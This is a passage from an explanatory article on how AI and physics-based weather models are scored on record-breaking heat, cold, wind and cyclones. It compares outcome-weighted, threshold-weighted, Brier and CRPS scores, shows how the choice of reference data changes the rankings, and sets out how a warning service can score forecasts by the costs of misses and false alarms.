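Suppose a city's daily maximum temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 36 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The temperature exceeds the record on about 2.3% of days, and on those days it averages 40.75 °C. The table compares two forecasters who each repeat a single forecast every day, using the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error).

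| Daily forecast | Error on all days | Error on record days | False alarms per 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 °C | 2.0 °C | 4.8 °C | 0 |
| 40.75 °C | 5.2 °C | 0.7 °C | 977 |

Judged on record days alone, the second forecaster looks excellent, and no other constant forecast would score better.

Skilful forecasts can score worse than exaggerated ones in the same way. In a simulation, Lerch and colleagues compared the best possible forecast with one that always added 2.5 to it, for outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. Over all 10,000 cases, the average squared error was 0.67 for the best forecast and 6.96 for the exaggerated one. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that even sorting cases by outcome before scoring them biases the evaluation.

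The same selection affects how the public judges forecasters. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for not warning the public. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them three years later.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the problem and ran a second test on cases in which the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the old record. HRES did better on that test too. The test includes false alarms but leaves out records that a model failed to forecast, and the set of cases differs from model to model.

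### Training for the average

When an AI model gives a single forecast, developers usually train it to minimise the average squared or absolute error. The best forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes under squared error and the median under absolute error.

Suppose that, given today's weather, tomorrow's temperature has a mean of 39 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The best single forecast is 39 °C, even though there is a 31% chance of breaking the 40 °C record. When the record is broken on such a day, the temperature averages 41.3 °C, so the forecast is on average 2.3 °C too low, and better training could not remove this error.

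Averaging also blurs local features. If a storm is equally likely to bring winds of 30 metres per second to either of two towns and leave the other at 10, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 20 for both. Neither town gets a storm forecast, although one of them is certain to have a storm.

*Beyond the record* points out that even an ideal forecast of the average can fall further short as the record margin grows. In the earlier example of the city with a mean of 36 °C, a model's forecasts might account for three quarters of the variance in temperature, leaving a random error of 1 °C. For an actual temperature *y*, the forecasts would then average 36 + 0.75 × (*y* − 36).

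| Actual temperature | Average forecast | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 39 °C | 1 °C |
| 42 °C | 40.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 44 °C | 42 °C | 2 °C |

The shortfall grows in a straight line, as in the April study, even though this model has no cap and no difficulty extrapolating. The slope would be better evidence of a cap. Each additional degree adds 0.25 °C to the shortfall here, but would add a full degree if there were a hard cap at the old record. To demonstrate even a soft cap, researchers would have to show that the AI models' errors grow faster than those of an ideal forecast of the average.

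However, averaging does not fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) attributes HRES's advantage to its being a single simulation of the atmosphere, which doesn't shrink towards the average. But if that simulation is one random draw from the possible outcomes, it adds a random error of its own. Even on a record day in the example, when the actual temperature is 42 °C, the ideal average has a smaller root-mean-square error (1.7 °C) than an ideal single simulation (2 °C).

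HRES must therefore have had some other advantage, such as better information, a tendency towards extreme values, or more favourable data for checking its forecasts. Wessel and colleagues report that on heat records, HRES forecast a higher temperature than the average of the European Centre's own set of simulations in more than 80% of cases. A random draw from the same distribution would be above that average about half the time, so HRES seems to forecast higher temperatures than those simulations in such conditions.

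### Four scores for extreme events

The outcome-weighted squared error is the score behind the April study's main result:

Σ *rᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)² / Σ *rᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is the forecast, *yᵢ* is the outcome, and *rᵢ* is 1 if the outcome was a record and 0 otherwise. It penalises misses and ignores false alarms.

The threshold-weighted squared error includes every case. It divides the ordinary squared error into a part that belongs to values above a threshold *t* and a part that belongs to values below it, then keeps only the upper part:

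(*y* − *t*)₊² − (*x* − *t*)₊² − 2(*y* − *x*)(*x* − *t*)₊

where (*z*)₊ is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a threshold of 40 °C. A forecast of 38 °C on a day that reaches 42 °C is a miss and gets a penalty of 4. A forecast of 42 °C on a day that reaches 38 °C is a false alarm and gets a penalty of 12. The ordinary squared error is 16 in both cases, but this score penalises the false alarm three times as heavily.

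The other two scores are for forecasts that give probabilities. Such forecasts often come from an ensemble, a set of simulations that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. If 3 of 10 simulations exceed the record, the forecast probability is 30%. The Brier score is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It measures only whether the temperature passes the threshold, not by how much.

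The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up Brier scores for every temperature above the threshold:

∫ₜ^∞ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

where *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than *z*, and 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the actual temperature was no higher than *z* and 0 otherwise. The table applies both scores to three ensembles of ten simulations, with a record of 40 °C. Lower scores are better.

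| Ensemble | Brier, no record | Brier, actual 42 °C | Weighted CRPS, no record | Weighted CRPS, actual 42 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at or below 40 °C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Seven at or below 40 °C, two at 41 °C, one at 43 °C | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| All ten at 42 °C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both are proper scores, which reward honest probabilities. They also give a confident miss and an equally confident false alarm the same penalty, as the first and last rows show.

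### Different scores, different winners

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much the choice of score matters. The team included Zhongwei Zhang, lead author of the April study. They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer AI model, Aurora, using forecasts from the same 708 starting times in 2022 and checking them all against the same data.

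HRES generally had the lowest outcome-weighted error for heat, cold and wind records, as in April. Aurora generally had the lowest threshold-weighted squared error, and on that measure HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

The reversal comes from the numbers of misses and false alarms. The table gives approximate figures per 100 heat records that occurred, calculated from the published rates for lead times of one to ten days combined.

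| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES forecast the most records correctly but also gave by far the most false alarms. Neither score is neutral, because the outcome-weighted error leaves out false alarms and the threshold-weighted error penalises them more than misses. False alarms account for 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted error on heat.

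The team also split each model's error into two parts, one reflecting how informative its forecasts are and one caused by poor calibration. The models were similarly informative, and most of the differences in error came from calibration. This comparison is somewhat unfair to HRES, because the calibration measure assumes that forecasts are meant to predict the average.

An earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026), removes calibration from the comparison. The team first converted each model's forecasts into probabilities, based on what happened after similar forecasts. For example, if the temperature passed the record of 40 °C on 30% of the days for which a model forecast 38 °C, then its forecast of 38 °C means a 30% chance of a new record. The team then scored these probabilities with the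 threshold-weighted CRPS.

The evaluation used 2020 forecasts from HRES and the three AI models in the April study, with about 20 million pairs of forecasts and outcomes for each variable and lead time. For monthly records, GraphCast beat HRES at every lead time on temperature, wind, air pressure and rainfall.

This score measures potential accuracy, because the conversion uses the same 2020 outcomes as the test. A weather service would have to learn the conversion from earlier years. When the team used 2018 and 2019 data to do this for Pangu-Weather and HRES, the ranking mostly stayed the same for the hottest 1% of temperatures and comparable extremes. But the accuracy lost by not using the 2020 outcomes generally grew as the threshold became more extreme.

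HRES's advantage on records extends beyond the outcome-weighted error, although Biegert and colleagues wrote in their October study that it appears to be specific to that measure. When the April study varied the temperature at which each forecast would trigger a warning, HRES had higher precision than the AI models at the same recall. Precision accounts for false alarms, so the forecaster's dilemma can't explain this result. In the October study, HRES also remained ahead at short lead times on the score for potential accuracy.

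### AI ensembles beyond past records

Leonardo Olivetti, who studies AI weather forecasting at Uppsala University, told Tandon that the AI models in the April study belong to an older generation that produces a single forecast. Newer models produce ensembles, and Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing those models too.

*Beyond the record* compares four AI ensembles with IFS-ENS, the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, on land temperatures and winds in 2022. It defines records by the extremes in ERA5 from 1979 to 2021. The table shows how much lower the threshold-weighted CRPS was for the AI ensembles than for IFS-ENS.

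| Type of record | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Cold | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |

The results for wind were weaker. In forecasts two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles scored 16% to 19% better than IFS-ENS, but the fourth, a reduced version of Google's GenCast, scored 29% worse.

The researchers then raised the threshold beyond the old record by up to two standard deviations of the local monthly extremes. In two-day heat forecasts, the AI ensembles' advantage grew to between 55% and 62%. In ten-day wind forecasts, only one of the four was still better than IFS-ENS.

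WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble from Google, scored much better than IFS-ENS on extreme heat, mainly because it gave fewer false alarms. Two days ahead, IFS-ENS predicted heat at the highest threshold about eight times as often as it occurred. WeatherNext 2's score was 61% better over all cases, but in the cases where such heat occurred, it was 18% worse when the researchers scored the whole forecast distribution. There were only 28 of those cases, and some were probably from the same heatwave. When extreme cold occurred, WeatherNext 2 did better than IFS-ENS, with about half the error above the severity threshold.

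Wessel and colleagues tested how well WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast forecast heat in 2022, up to five days ahead. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than that of IFS-ENS, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every simulation in IFS-ENS, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than in every IFS-ENS simulation, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier.

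The team also applied a standard statistical correction to IFS-ENS, as many weather services do. This reduced the share of records that exceeded every simulation to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for the AI ensembles. Much of the gap therefore came from a bias that forecasters already know how to correct. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the original's, so it still did worse overall than either AI model.

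For tropical cyclones, the result depends on which property of the storm researchers score. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* scores forecast positions by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability density that an ensemble assigns to the storm's actual location. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat IFS-ENS on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN's forecast peak winds were too weak at short and medium lead times, while those of IFS-ENS were within 10% of the reference. The researchers took the peak wind from each simulation before averaging, so the blurring described above can't explain the weak winds.

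The cyclone study also selects its cases by outcome. It includes only cyclones that formed, and the position score uses only simulations in which the storm appeared. Predicting many cyclones that never formed would therefore not lower an ensemble's score.

### Two versions of the true weather

Weather stations don't measure the temperature everywhere, so researchers usually check global forecasts against a reconstruction such as ERA5, which most AI developers also use to train their models. The European Centre also produces an operational analysis, which provides the starting conditions for HRES and shows more local detail than ERA5, especially in mountains.

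ERA5 and the operational analysis often differ on extremes. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Suppose the old record in a mountain valley is 40 °C, and today's temperature is 39.5 °C in ERA5 and 41 °C in the operational analysis. Scoring against the operational analysis instead of ERA5 changes a forecast of 41 °C from a false alarm to exactly right, and a forecast of 39.5 °C from exactly right to a missed record.

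The April study's main comparison scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against the operational analysis. Zhang and colleagues also compared operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES, scoring all three against the operational analysis, and HRES still did better. But the operational analysis may favour HRES, because the European Centre produces both with the same forecasting system.

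*Beyond the record* repeats the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, using both ERA5 and the operational analysis as references. Two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when the researchers used ERA5 both to identify the records and to measure the errors. When they measured the errors of the same forecasts for the same events against the operational analysis, HRES had the smallest errors. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with every combination of references.

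AI ensembles also score best when their forecasts are checked against the dataset they were trained on. The operational AI models in Wessel and colleagues' study were trained on the operational analysis and clearly beat IFS-ENS when scored against it. When scored against ERA5, they had worse Brier scores than IFS-ENS for records three days ahead. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, showed the reverse pattern in 2020.

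To check this, the team scored the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. No AI model in the study had trained directly on these measurements, although both analyses use them. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than that of IFS-ENS three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. This supports the result for heat, but half of the station records were still hotter than every simulation in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for IFS-ENS.

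### Temperature, wind and extrapolation

The replies are more convincing on temperature. AI ensembles beat the main physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, on proper scores, and the station data support this for heat. However, the evidence comes from a single year, and the largest gains on extreme heat reflect false alarms by IFS-ENS. Some of those false alarms may come from comparing IFS-ENS with records from ERA5, whose climate differs from the model's own.

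Much of the April study's warning still holds for wind. HRES has smaller errors on wind records whichever reference is used, AI ensembles gain less on wind than on temperature, and the cyclones they predict are too weak.

The April study is also right about how to read a single AI forecast. A service that warned only when GraphCast's forecast exceeded the old record would have missed 70% of heat records in 2022, which is a good reason to convert such forecasts into probabilities before using them. The advice to run both kinds of model makes sense whichever team is right about the cause.

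The claim that the structure of AI models generally prevents them from extrapolating is much weaker, because an ideal forecast of the average can produce the same pattern of errors. But the replies don't prove that AI models can extrapolate either, because, as in Dubai, weather that breaks a local record may resemble weather the model has learned from elsewhere.

### Choosing a score from the costs of a decision

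A warning service can avoid much of this dispute by basing its scoring on the decision whether to warn. It needs to choose a harmful event, such as a dangerously hot night, rather than any monthly record. It should score forecasts at the lead time when someone has to act, and include every day when it could have issued a warning.

The service also has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Equal weights are rarely appropriate when lives are at risk, although false alarms also do harm and can lead people to ignore the next warning. The table applies three ratios of miss weight to false-alarm weight to the counts for heat records in 2022. Each false alarm counts as 1 unit, and the totals are per 100 records.

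| Warning rule | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 5 | Miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow HRES | 146 | 334 | 1,039 |
| Follow GraphCast | 100 | 380 | 1,430 |
| Follow Aurora | 84 | 376 | 1,471 |
| Follow Pangu-Weather | 100 | 428 | 1,658 |
| Never warn | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |

If a miss and a false alarm count equally, following Aurora is the best option and following HRES is worse than never warning. HRES becomes the best option once a miss counts a little over three times as much as a false alarm. Biegert and colleagues caution that the threshold-weighted squared error may not suit users for whom a miss is worse than a false alarm.

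The table still isn't a fair test of the AI models, because it assumes that the service warns only when the forecast exceeds the record. The service could instead warn when Aurora's forecast comes within a degree of the record, which would catch more events and cause more false alarms. A fair comparison would first use earlier data to find the best warning level for each model.

With probability forecasts, the costs determine the best warning level, as in the earlier example of emergency advice. If a miss costs *R* times as much as a false alarm, that level is 1/(1 + *R*), or about 5% for *R* = 20. The service can then score each system by its total cost at that level:

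total cost = *R* × misses + false alarms

The Brier score is equivalent to averaging such costs evenly over all warning levels from 0% to 100%, after scaling them so that the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm always add up to the same total. Half of those levels are above 50%, where a false alarm costs more than a miss. The Brier score can therefore favour a system that is worse for a particular service. In this invented example, two perfectly calibrated systems forecast dangerous heat over 1,000 days, and it occurs on 20 of them.

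| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a high probability | 100 days at 15% | 10 days at 90% |
| Heat on those days | 15 | 9 |
| Heat on the other days | 5 of 900 | 11 of 990 |
| Brier score | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 | 20 | 12 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 | 185 | 221 |

System B has the better Brier score because it is nearly certain about a few days. But a service for which a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm should choose System A, because it misses 5 dangerous days instead of 11, even though it raises 84 more false alarms. The service doesn't need to know the exact ratio, since System A is the better choice at any ratio from 15 to 100.

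Some decisions are about how much to supply rather than whether to issue a warning. In the earlier staffing example, the penalty for a missing nurse was nine times the penalty for an idle one, so the best plan was to schedule enough nurses to meet demand 90% of the time. The average penalty over all days is a proper score. A grid operator can compare forecasts of electricity demand in the same way, using penalties for missing and idle gigawatts.
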